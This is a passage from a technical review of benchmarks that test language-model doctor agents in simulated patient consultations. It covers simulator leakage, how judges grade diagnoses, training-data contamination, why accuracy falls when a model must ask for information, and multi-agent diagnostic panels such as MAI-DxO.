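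In all five tests, the patient's condition stays the same while the doctor works. The man with the clot gets no worse if the doctor spends 15 turns on his family history. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simulated hospital in which each decision changes what happens next. A "hospital engine" would track conditions such as free beds and staff workload. Such a simulation could penalize delay, which would matter for a panel that orders many tests before it commits to a diagnosis.

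### When the file has no answer

An exam question contains perhaps a dozen or two findings, but a doctor can order hundreds of tests. Every simulated consultation therefore needs a way to answer requests that its case file does not cover, and all the usual ways have drawbacks.

AgentClinic's results agent may reply "Normal Readings" when a test is missing from its data. This is often a sensible guess, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain case suspects a clot and orders a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs. Clinicians use this scan as an alternative to CT, but the case file doesn't list it. If the results agent reports a normal scan, the doctor receives strong evidence against the correct diagnosis, even though it ordered a reasonable test.

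The reply "not available" avoids false results, but it can give the doctor a clue. Case files tend to record the tests that mattered for the real diagnosis, so a missing test suggests that the doctor is pursuing the wrong one. Nori and colleagues noticed this in their pilot studies, where their first Gatekeeper's "Not Available" replies showed doctors which requests departed from the published case and discouraged other valid lines of reasoning.

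Some invented numbers show how strong the clue can be. Suppose the doctor thinks an embolism and an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) are equally likely, and that case files include the confirming scan for the patient's true disease 90% of the time and the scan for a rival disease 20% of the time. The doctor orders the scan for a dissection and hears that it is not available. The doctor would get that reply in 10% of cases with a dissection and 80% of cases with an embolism. The odds of a dissection therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:8, and its probability from 50% to about 11%, even though no scan was done.

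Nori and colleagues responded by having the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without telling the doctor that it is invented. This removes the gap, but the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and may leak it by inventing results that are more typical of the disease than real ones would be. An abnormal result alone is not a leak, because a real patient with the disease might well have one.

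A simulator that knows the diagnosis can make a test much more informative than it is in a hospital, even if each reply looks plausible by itself. Suppose a blood test is abnormal in 60% of real patients who have a disease and in 10% of those who don't. An abnormal result multiplies the odds of the disease by six, which should raise a doctor's estimate from 20% to 60%. A simulator that follows the textbook too closely might return an abnormal result in 95% of cases with the disease and 5% of cases without it. The same result would then multiply the odds by 19 and raise the estimate from 20% to about 83%.

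MeDxBench's "I don't know" reply avoids invented answers, but it has the same weakness as "not available". Sanghvi and colleagues instruct their doctor agent to change its line of questioning when it gets this reply. That is sensible when a patient can't answer, but here it also steers the agent away from subjects that the case's author left out. They acknowledge a different problem, that real patients rarely say "I don't know" over and over.

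When a case lacks a test result, ClinVerse uses ClinLab, a model trained to predict the result from the context of the case. Chen and colleagues object to replying "unavailable" or "normal" because a doctor agent can learn to exploit the pattern of missing results. The risk is greater in ClinVerse than in a test that only measures performance, because they also use it to train doctor agents, and training would reward any shortcut that worked. Their paper lists SDBench among the environments that often give such replies, but this doesn't fit Nori and colleagues' account of SDBench's Gatekeeper or the paper's own comparison table, which credits SDBench with handling missing examinations.

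A trained predictor may reproduce the natural variation in test results better than a general language model does. But its predictions could still reveal the diagnosis to the doctor if its input includes that diagnosis or a finding that only one disease produces.

### Accusations of leakage

Sanghvi and colleagues argue that several earlier systems weaken the diagnostic task by giving the doctor information it should have to find, and that this can inflate accuracy. They describe four ways in which it happens:

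- MediQ gives the doctor part of the case at the start.
- MediQ, DDO and MEDDxAgent let the doctor choose from a list or a limited set of diseases.
- SDBench, DynamiCare, MEDDxAgent and MedKGI allow the simulator to invent information using the correct diagnosis.
- MedAgentSim converts cases into structured fields, which occasionally contain information that reveals the diagnosis.

These four problems are not equally serious. An opening sentence makes the task easier, but real doctors often start with a referral note. A list of options changes what the test measures, but anyone who reads the method can see this. Invented results are the most troubling because neither the doctor nor a reader of the final score can tell how much they helped.

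The criticism of structured fields doesn't apply to AgentClinic's CT entry, which names the embolism as a radiologist's report would. A doctor who orders the right scan should see that result, and the entry would be a leak only if the doctor received it without asking. MeDxBench's deletions carry the opposite risk of removing evidence that the doctor should get on request. Sanghvi and colleagues checked by hand that they had kept the clinically relevant evidence.

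Nori and colleagues tested their Gatekeeper for leaks by asking a panel of physicians to review 508 of its replies, some based on the published case and some invented. The physicians looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations of results, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

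Only 1.6% of replies were flagged, which is reassuring about obvious leaks, but each consultation contains many replies. Physicians playing the doctor in SDBench made about 14 requests per case. At that rate, if flagged replies occur at random, about one consultation in five would contain at least one.

The review is less informative about invented results that are slightly too typical of the diagnosis, because reviewers can't easily detect this by reading replies one at a time. A more direct test would have the same doctors consult two Gatekeepers, one that is given the diagnosis and one that isn't, and compare the doctors' accuracy with each. The second Gatekeeper would still have the rest of the case, so it could keep its invented results reasonably consistent.

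Leaks may not affect all doctors equally. If a panel orders more unusual tests than a single model, it will receive more invented results. Any clues to the diagnosis in those results would raise the panel's score and look like a benefit of deliberation. A panel that keeps a written list of hypotheses might also learn more from an answer of "I don't know", because it has a record of which disease prompted each question.

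### How the simulated patient affects the score

Even simulated patients that don't reveal the answer can differ in how much they help the doctor. Schmidgall and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the model that played the patient. The doctor's accuracy was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. Over 215 cases, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral led to about nine and thirteen fewer correct diagnoses than GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval for the 52% figure is 44% to 58%, so the ranking of the three patients is uncertain.

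Schmidgall and colleagues read the dialogues and concluded that GPT-3.5 more often repeats the doctor's question back without adding anything, which is a plausible reason for the difference. When a doctor asked about muscle twitching or cramps, a GPT-3.5 patient replied only that it had had no twitching or cramps. A GPT-4 patient asked about recent infections mentioned several colds and a stomach bug. These examples come from different questions, though, and the GPT-3.5 patient may have had nothing more to tell.

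They also suspect that a doctor understands a patient better when the same model plays both. As the doctor, GPT-3.5 scored 38% with a GPT-4 patient and 37% with a GPT-3.5 patient, and they had expected a much larger drop with the weaker patient. This is weak evidence, because a doctor that asks poor questions may gain little from a better patient. Either way, their advice to evaluate a doctor agent with several patient models is sound.

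Other researchers who reuse the cases may simulate the patient with a different model. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, for example, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o-mini in all three supporting roles. That is reasonable for comparing doctor agents within the study, since they all face the same simulator. But if one of its scores differs from an original AgentClinic score by a few points, the change of simulator could be the cause.

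To check realism, Schmidgall and colleagues had three clinicians rate 20 dialogues on scales from 1 to 10. The doctor averaged 6.2, the results agent 6.3 and the patient 6.7. The clinicians complained that the patient was wordy and repeated questions. The raters' initials match those of three of the paper's authors, so the review was not independent. The raters also had no real consultations to score for comparison, so it is hard to judge how good these averages are.

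They also noted a more serious problem. When the doctor ordered a complete blood count, the results agent returned only two of its values, and it did not return the levels of clotting factors VIII and IX. Low levels of these factors define the two main forms of hemophilia. A doctor that suspected hemophilia and ordered the right test could therefore miss the diagnosis because of missing results, and this would be scored as the doctor's error. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that a database could return results more reliably than a language model.

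Johri and colleagues made expert review a regular part of CRAFT-MD. Medical experts read a subset of the conversations and judge whether the patient invented facts, answered appropriately or used medical terms that a layperson wouldn't. They also check whether the doctor gathered the relevant history and whether the grader matches diagnoses reliably. With this review, the doctor's mistakes can be distinguished from the simulator's, which isn't possible from a single accuracy figure.

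The experts review only a small part of the test. Johri and colleagues estimate that a test of 10,000 conversations needs 15 to 16 hours of expert time, and that an expert takes about four minutes to evaluate one conversation. At that speed, the experts would read about 230 conversations, or a little over 2%. The study's detailed expert analysis also concentrates on skin diseases. A simulated patient that describes a rash well might still do poorly with chest pain, or with a case that depends on laboratory values.

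### Deciding whether two diagnoses match

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam question by comparing letters, but marking a free response takes judgement because many pairs of answers are harder to match than "PE" and "pulmonary embolism".

Nori and colleagues give the example of "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*", two names for an infection of the heart's lining. The second is more specific because it identifies the bacterium, but they note that physicians who used either name might treat the patient identically. If the second is the reference diagnosis and the doctor gives the first, SDBench's judge would probably accept the answer, since its scale allows for a missing detail that leaves treatment largely unchanged. MeDxBench's judge should reject it, because Sanghvi and colleagues count any answer more general than the reference as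 wrong. AgentClinic's moderator only has to decide whether the two are the same disease, and its verdict could depend on which model plays the role.

Accuracy figures from different tests therefore can't be compared directly. MeDxBench is strict about general answers, but in the 546 cases that have more than one correct diagnosis, matching any of them is enough.

The judge in SDBench runs on OpenAI's o3, reads the full case file and scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis gets a 5 if it is identical to the reference or more specific, and a 4 if the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong. Only these two scores count as correct. An answer that names the right disease alongside an unrelated one gets a 3, which discourages doctors from listing several possibilities in the hope that one is right.

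To validate this judge, physicians at the company graded 112 diagnoses themselves. Half came from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. Nori and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of diagnoses on which the two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human diagnoses.

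The judge and the physicians disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, so the lower figure makes their agreement look worse than it was. A few disagreements lower kappa sharply when graders accept nearly every diagnosis, as they do for a very accurate system. If two graders each accepted 90% of 56 diagnoses, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance, and just three disagreements would lower kappa to 0.70.

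In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. This gives no sign that o3 grades MAI-DxO leniently, even though MAI-DxO also ran on o3 in the main experiments. But the sample is small, and an error rate of about 4% could matter when a panel and a single model differ by only a few points.

AgentClinic's moderator has had less scrutiny. Schmidgall and colleagues cite research in which strong language models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Deciding whether two names refer to the same disease is a different task. In the journal version, they acknowledge that they did not explore how much the results depend on the moderator's model or instructions.

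Chen and colleagues grade answers with a program instead of a model. Each case in ClinVerse has a diagnosis code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and the doctor must submit a code as its answer. The program checks whether the two codes match at several levels of detail. The same answer always gets the same mark, but the mark is only as reliable as the code in the hospital record, which may be wrong or incomplete.

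ClinVerse also scores the consultation itself. Chen and colleagues give each fact the patient could report a weight of 3 if it is key evidence, 2 if it supports the diagnosis and 1 if it is background. The information score is the total weight of the facts the doctor obtained, divided by the total weight of all the facts not disclosed at the start. Suppose the man with chest pain has four undisclosed facts: the sudden onset (3), his smoking (2), the absence of leg swelling (2) and his blood pressure medicine (1). A doctor who learned only about the onset and the smoking would score 5/8, or 62.5%.

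A similar score measures how many of the recorded tests the doctor ordered. It can show whether a panel gathers more evidence than a single model, which final accuracy does not measure. However, the standard is the hospital's choice of tests, so a doctor who reached the right diagnosis with three well-chosen tests would score lower than one who ordered everything in the record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not assess whether each decision was clinically optimal.

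### Cases the model may have read before

A consultation made from an exam question keeps the same disease and most of the question's details. MedQA is public, so a doctor model's training data may include the original question and its answer, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on a question about a 45-year-old whose chest pain began on a dog walk might reproduce the memorized answer as soon as the patient mentions the dog.

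Schmidgall and colleagues discuss the risk of contamination in both versions of their paper. They take the fact that a model's MedQA score only weakly predicts its AgentClinic score as some evidence against contamination. But contamination could itself weaken this relationship by raising exam scores without helping the model to question a patient. At best, the weak relationship suggests that memorized exam answers don't carry over fully into consultations. The journal version adds that the new format breaks the direct link between question and answer, but accepts that contamination cannot be ruled out.

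Johri and colleagues looked for memorized text with MELD, which gives a model the beginning of a passage and measures how closely the continuation matches the original. They found no overlap between their 2,000 cases and GPT-4's training data. MELD is usually right when it flags a text, but nobody knows how many memorized texts it misses. It also tests only for near-verbatim recall, and a model could have learned that certain findings go with a certain disease without being able to reproduce the question. The 100 new skin cases they wrote and kept private offer better protection against memorization.

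Recent cases can also help test for memorization. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases in SDBench, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of these cases appeared after the tested models' training data ended. The AI systems tended to do better on them than on the full set, though we would expect them to do worse if their scores came from memorized cases. But the new cases might be easier, and the protection is temporary because later models can train on them.

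In MeDxBench, when given the complete case, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 68.6% of the MedQA cases and 31.7% of those from DiagnosisArena, a set of published case reports. On a different set of case reports, taken from the PubMed database, it scored 92.0%, and Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 91% and 93%. Sanghvi and colleagues see the high PubMed scores as a possible sign of contamination. The PubMed reports may also contain more decisive test results, which would make them easy even for a model that had never read them.

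Contamination may raise a model's score more when it reads the full case than when it questions a simulated patient, because the full text is closer to what the model saw in training than a series of short answers is. The gap between the two scores would then overstate how much accuracy the model loses by having to ask for information.

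## Why accuracy falls when the model must ask

A single doctor agent usually diagnoses fewer patients correctly when it has to question them than when it reads the same cases in full. A panel of agents might recover some of this lost accuracy, because one agent may think of a question that another would miss. But discussion can't restore a missing list of answer options or produce a finding that the case file lacks. How much a panel could gain therefore depends on why the single agent loses accuracy.

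### GPT-4's losses, one change at a time

Johri and colleagues, in their *Nature Medicine* article on CRAFT-MD, gave GPT-4 the same 2,000 cases in four forms, each tested with four answer options and again in free response. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are out of date, but the design still shows how to separate the causes of the drop in accuracy.

| What GPT-4 had when it answered | With four options | Free response |
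|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own consultation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that consultation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 19.3 points when a consultation replaced the written case but the answer options remained. Removing the options from the written case lowered accuracy by 33.4 points. Making both changes lowered it by 55.6 points, slightly more than the sum of the two. The missing options account for 60% to 65% of the total drop, depending on which change we make first. Well over half of the difference between a model's exam score and its free-response score in a consultation may therefore be unrelated to asking questions.

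Lucky guesses explain only part of GPT-4's higher score with answer options. In free response, it solved 48.6% of the written cases. If it had answered those correctly again and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it would have scored about 61%. It scored 82% with options, so they must also have helped it recognize the right diagnosis or rule out wrong ones.

Some cases also have more than one possible answer once the options are removed. Medical experts found skin cases in the public datasets that fitted several diagnoses and needed more detail on symptoms, medicines or examination. GPT-4 and the other models did better in free response on the cases with only one possible diagnosis. Discussion could not reliably settle the others. But ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy, because dermatologists who read the skin cases scored 86% with options and 87% without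 them.

Newer models can still be sensitive to the answer options. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on a large collection of medical benchmarks. One set of exam-style questions had two versions, one with four options and one with an extra wrong option. Adding the extra option and reshuffling the options considerably lowered some models' accuracy, and smaller models tended to lose more accuracy.

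The lower rows of the CRAFT-MD table help to explain the rest of GPT-4's loss, which came from the consultation. With answer options, follow-up questions raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 62.7%. This recovered just over a third of what it lost by starting from the patient's opening description instead of the full case, and the share was almost the same in free response. But follow-up questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral-v2-7b, a small model, from 44.8% to 42.6% with options.

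The summary contained only details that the patient had already revealed, so it made the evidence easier to use without adding to it. With answer options, the summary recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points lost in the consultation. In free response, it recovered 0.8 of 22.2 points, which was not a statistically significant gain. Most of the loss probably came from facts that GPT-4 never obtained, although a summary may also drop a useful detail or keep a description that is vaguer than the one in the written case.

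The simulated patient can also lower accuracy. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that its answers were relevant and complete 94.25% of the time, and that incomplete answers usually followed messages containing several questions. When the doctor asked about a symptom that the written case didn't mention, the patient sometimes denied having it, which could mislead the doctor. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' on 93.35% of diagnoses. Its errors affect free-response scores for both written cases and consultations, so they can't easily explain the gap between the two.

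### Three ways to miss the same diagnosis

Suppose a doctor agent diagnoses a heart attack in the man with the clot in his lung. The agent may never have ordered the D-dimer test, may have received the raised result and failed to use it, or may have stopped after three turns when it could have ordered the test in the fourth.

A panel could respond to each failure differently. One agent could propose the D-dimer, another could reread the dialogue and point out the raised value, and a third could object that the evidence doesn't yet support a diagnosis. Final accuracy can't show which of these would have helped, because all three failures produce the same wrong answer.

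Johri and colleagues had dermatologists rate 180 consultations about skin diseases, 45 for each of four models, to check whether the models missed relevant questions or stopped too early. The dermatologists judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of its consultations. They could identify a single most likely diagnosis from what it had learned by the end in only 53%, whether or not GPT-4 had named that diagnosis. GPT-3.5 reached 31% on both measures.

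GPT-4 took a complete history in 32 consultations, and a single diagnosis stood out in 24. So in at least eight consultations, the history was complete but no single diagnosis stood out. More questions about the history would probably not have helped in those cases. The doctor may have needed an examination or a photograph, and the dermatologists said that many of the public cases required an image. In the 13 consultations with an incomplete history, a second agent that asked better questions might have helped.

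AgentClinic offers a cruder test of how unasked questions affect accuracy. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the limit from 20 turns to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, which they attribute to missing information. Raising the limit to 30 slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because the longer dialogue was harder to process. So by 20 turns, GPT-4 seems to have been limited less by the number of turns than by its choice of questions or its use of the answers.

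The turn limit also matters for panels. A panel of five could use up a 20-turn consultation in four rounds if each member puts its own question to the patient. Members who first discuss privately and agree on one good question use only one turn and still draw on several opinions.

A model's failure to use evidence is clearest when it has the evidence from the start. Johri and colleagues gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 74 cases whose diagnosis depended heavily on a picture. In consultations with answer options, it scored 49.2% with the picture and 46.8% without it. In free response, it scored 14.5% with the picture and 8.7% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The picture may still have helped somewhat, since a sample this small could miss a modest benefit, but GPT-4V clearly got much less from it than it could have.

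### Counting the facts a doctor obtains

Newer models also lose accuracy when they have to ask, and we can now measure how much of each case they uncover. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) split 1,000 cases into small separate facts and, as AgentClinic does, divided each case between a simulated patient and a results agent. The patient selects the facts relevant to each question, as in MediQ, an earlier test of question-asking models. The patient gives at most two facts per reply, and the doctor has up to 16 turns.

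Their main measure, the information coverage rate, is the share of the relevant facts in the case file that the doctor obtains. Unlike ClinVerse's information score, it weights every fact equally, so in the chest-pain case the D-dimer would count the same as the name of the patient's blood pressure medicine. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis, so a doctor may not need high coverage.

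Ten models were on average about 20 percentage points less accurate in consultations, where they had to ask for information, than when they were given full information. GPT-5 was the strongest of the ten.

| Cases (200 in each set) | Full information | Consultation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic's MedQA cases | 97.5% | 78.0% | 31.3% |
| CRAFT-MD's skin cases | 93.5% | 75.0% | 54.9% |
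| ClinicalBench, from hospital records | 64.0% | 47.0% | 35.2% |
| DiagnosisArena, from published case reports | 75.0% | 47.0% | 55.4% |
| RareArena, on rare diseases | 75.0% | 37.0% | 42.7% |

On the MedQA cases, GPT-5 diagnosed 78% of patients correctly although it uncovered less than a third of the facts. These files contain about 28 facts on average, so it typically worked from about nine. Exam writers include many findings to rule out wrong options, and a strong model can often make the diagnosis without them. With rare diseases, GPT-5 obtained a larger share of the facts but lost half of its accuracy, probably because more of the missing facts mattered.

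Good coverage without good reasoning also produces poor results. The small Qwen2.5-7B uncovered 43.5% of the facts in the MedQA cases, more than GPT-5, but diagnosed only 43.0% of the patients correctly. Larger Qwen2.5 models were much more accurate but had similar coverage. A panel of models that all reason well could therefore still share the weakness of asking too little.

Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the instructions. In the full-information condition, Long and colleagues told the models to reason before giving a diagnosis, but they did not require this in the basic consultation. When they made GPT-5-mini write out its reasoning before every action, its accuracy on the MedQA consultations rose from 61.0% to 67.0%. Coverage barely changed, from 33.0% to 33.2%, so the model did not obtain noticeably more facts. The extra reasoning must have helped it use the facts better or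 choose more useful ones.

Splitting the descriptions into separate facts seems to have had little effect on accuracy by itself. When Long and colleagues compared the original descriptions with the separated facts joined together, accuracy differed by no more than 2.5 points on any of the five sets. A model can evidently diagnose from a plain list of facts if the list is complete.

### Separating the questioner from the diagnostician

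Long and colleagues also built REFINE, which divides the doctor's work among several roles. A collector questions the patient and orders tests. When it stops, an organizer summarizes the findings, a reasoner proposes a diagnosis, and a verifier checks whether the evidence supports it. If it doesn't, the verifier lists what is missing and sends the collector back to ask more, a step aimed at the failure to stop at the right time.

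They then used different models for the collector and for the other three roles. Averaged over the five sets of cases, the results were:

| Collector | Organizer, reasoner and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9% | 58.2% |

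A better collector barely helped a weak reasoner. When Qwen2.5-7B made the diagnosis, replacing the collector with GPT-5-mini raised coverage by seven points but accuracy by only half a point. In the best pair, the weaker model asked the questions and the stronger one did the rest.

GPT-5-mini's better use of the evidence doesn't account for all of that pair's success. Coverage rose from 46.0% to 63.9% when GPT-5-mini replaced Qwen2.5-7B in the other three roles, even though Qwen2.5-7B still asked the questions. The verifier's feedback had changed what Qwen2.5-7B asked and how long it kept asking. The experiment shows that one model can ask the questions while another reasons about the answers, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two skills.

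A simpler procedure gave GPT-5-mini nearly the same benefit as REFINE. Long and colleagues borrowed the summary method from CRAFT-MD, in which one model completes the consultation and then diagnoses from a summary. Averaging their results for GPT-5-mini over the five sets gives an accuracy of 40.7% for the basic consultation, 51.0% for the summary method and 51.5% for REFINE. The verifier's feedback in REFINE thus added only half a point over the summary method for GPT-5-mini, and about two points for Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B.

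The summary method worked much better here than for GPT-4 in free response, perhaps partly because it also changed the consultation. GPT-5-mini's average coverage rose from about 40% to 52%, whereas Johri and colleagues summarized consultations that were already finished. A model that only has to gather evidence may be less likely to stop at the first plausible diagnosis. If so, part of the benefit of dividing the work comes from postponing the diagnosis, which a single agent could also do.

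Long and colleagues varied the turn limit for Qwen2.5-72B on the DiagnosisArena cases, with and without REFINE. Coverage and accuracy both rose sharply over the first few turns and then levelled off. Coverage tended to level off slightly later than accuracy, so the last facts collected did little to improve the diagnosis.

### Exam scores as a guide to consultations

In AgentClinic, some models lost more accuracy than others, and MedQA scores only weakly predicted accuracy in consultations. Exam scores would therefore have been a poor way to choose a doctor agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the MedQA-based cases correctly and GPT-4 51.6%, but the newer GPT-4o diagnosed only 34.2%, slightly less than GPT-3.5 at 36.6%. Llama 3 70B scored 19%, and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. All of these models are now old. The consultations also lack the exam's answer options, so a model that depends heavily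 on them would drop in the ranking even if it asked good questions.

*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) avoided this problem by keeping the answer options in both conditions. Models answered questions from six medical datasets, first with the full text and then after a consultation of up to 20 turns. Every model scored lower after the consultation, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation was 0.94.

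These correlations offer limited reassurance. The figure of 0.94 must come from the two models' scores on the separate datasets, because one pair of scores per model would give only two points, which always lie exactly on a line. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect only that hard datasets are hard in both conditions. The correlation could also be high even if every model's accuracy fell sharply.

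Oh and colleagues propose an accuracy score that multiplies a model's consultation accuracy by the ratio of its consultation accuracy to its written accuracy. A model that gets 80% on the written questions and 60% after consultations scores 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. This score alone doesn't show how far accuracy fell. Claude Sonnet 4's published score of 0.47 on one set of licensing-exam-style questions could mean a consultation accuracy anywhere from 47%, if accuracy didn't fall, to 69%, if its written accuracy was 100%.

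Accuracy also falls in AutoMedic because the doctor sees the final question and its options only after the consultation has ended. If the question is about which drug to choose, the doctor may have finished the consultation without asking about allergies. A clinician normally knows what decision is needed, so deciding what to ask is probably harder in AutoMedic than in practice.

Models can also fail because they can't manage the conversation. In one dialogue from Oh and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 asks about a patient's cough, orders a blood count and ends the consultation in the same message, before the patient can answer. Med42-v2, a model trained further on medical data, answered its own questions. In a panel, errors like these could stop the consultation before deliberation could help.

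Medical training seems to make this problem worse in some models. Long and colleagues tested Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on clinical data. With full information, the two models scored 68.0% and 67.0% on the MedQA cases. In consultations, Meditron3-8B fell to 20.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only to 57.5%. Oh and colleagues also found that most of their medically trained models did worse than general ones, and they suspect that training on exam questions weakens the ability to converse. Warner and colleagues found that medical training usually improved scores, but their benchmarks consist mostly of questions answered in a single reply.

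Medmarks tests much newer models on a set of benchmarks that includes MedQA and AgentClinic. Its rankings show that success on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the benchmarks with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice questions, but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. This is weak evidence about consultations in particular, because AgentClinic is only one of the open-ended benchmarks. The overall rankings also use win rates, which measure how often a model outscores the others, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses in consultation.

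### How far the gap has narrowed

Accuracy in consultations has risen greatly since GPT-4. On AgentClinic's MedQA cases, GPT-4 scored 52% with 20 turns, and GPT-5 scored 78.0% with 16. Long and colleagues, who tested GPT-5, used their own simulator and a sample of 200 cases, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but those differences probably don't explain the whole 26-point gain.

GPT-5 lost less accuracy than GPT-4 when it had to question a patient instead of reading the full case. In free response, GPT-4 lost 22.2 percentage points on the CRAFT-MD cases when it had to hold a consultation, and GPT-5 lost 18.5 points on the 200 skin cases from the same test. As a share of the cases each model could solve with full information, the loss fell much further, from 46% to 20%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4's figures cover twelve specialties and GPT-5 could consult a results agent.

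A newer or stronger model doesn't always lose less accuracy when it must ask for information. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini fell from 92.0% with full information to 61.0% in consultations, while GLM-4.6 fell only from 86.0% to 72.0%. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may have further narrowed the gap between full information and consultations.

If we take GPT-5's full-information score as the ceiling, a panel built on GPT-5 could gain up to about 19.5 percentage points on the MedQA cases, and up to 38 on the rare-disease cases, by asking better questions and making better use of the answers. Discussion might also raise the ceiling by improving how the panel interprets a complete case, but GPT-5 already gets 97.5% of the MedQA cases right with full information, so that could add at most 2.5 points there.

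## Panels that decide what to ask and which tests to order

When a panel questions a patient, its discussion can change which evidence it collects. For example, the discussion might lead to a D-dimer test that nobody would otherwise have ordered. The benefit depends on how informative the new question or test is.

### How much a question is worth

A differential is a list of candidate diagnoses, each with a probability. Its uncertainty can be measured as entropy, in bits:

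*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of disease *i*. Entropy is zero when the doctor is certain and one bit when two diseases are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the differential minus its expected entropy after the answer:

gain = *H*(before) − Σ *P*(answer) × *H*(after that answer)

Suppose a doctor thinks an embolism and a heart attack are equally likely, and can order a test that is positive in 90% of patients with an embolism and negative in 90% of patients with a heart attack. The two results are equally likely, and either one moves the odds from 50:50 to 90:10, with a positive result favoring embolism and a negative one favoring heart attack. A 50:50 differential has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90:10 differential has 0.47 bits, so the test is expected to yield 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information.

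The doctor could instead ask about a symptom that 60% of patients with one disease have and 40% of patients with the other. The answer moves the odds only to 60:40, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the question yields 0.03 bits, about one eighteenth as much as the test.

The value of a test also depends on the differential, so discussion can help. If the doctor gives the embolism a probability of only 5%, the expected gain from the same test falls to 0.12 bits. If the embolism isn't on the list, the gain is zero. A colleague who argues for an embolism therefore makes the test look more worthwhile. If the colleague is wrong, the panel may pay for a test it didn't need.

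The calculation requires probabilities that a language model can only estimate, looks only one question ahead, and ignores both the price of a test and the harm of a missed disease. Even a system that uses it explicitly can do badly. In *DDO*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested one such planner, Uncertainty of Thoughts, with Qwen2.5-72B as the doctor. The planner asked only about one question for every ten patients. It beat a directly prompted model by 3 to 4 points on two sets of cases with 5 and 12 possible diseases, but lost by 12 points on a set with 27.

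Jia and colleagues blame the planner's tendency to drop a disease as soon as the patient denies a key symptom. In the example above, that denial lowers the probability of the disease only from 50% to 40%. A planner that drops the disease then can't return to it, whatever the patient's later answers are.

### One round of MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO, the panel that Nori and colleagues built at Microsoft, has five roles, all played by one language model:

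- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring and contrary evidence, and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
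- Dr. Checklist silently checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After these roles debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, commits to a diagnosis. Dr. Test-Chooser's task is an informal version of maximizing information gain, although Nori and colleagues don't describe calculating entropy.

In one case, published as a full transcript, the patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes scarring in many organs. Its second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which abnormal immune cells build up in the tissues, and its third was lymphoma.

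The panel then named the blood level of the antibody IgG4 as the decisive first test, and Dr. Test-Chooser added a blood count, basic blood chemistry and two markers of inflammation. Dr. Challenger pointed out that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved the order because the tests were cheap and none was a duplicate.

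The IgG4 level was normal. In the next round, the panel moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third and ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first. It ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All three results supported Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

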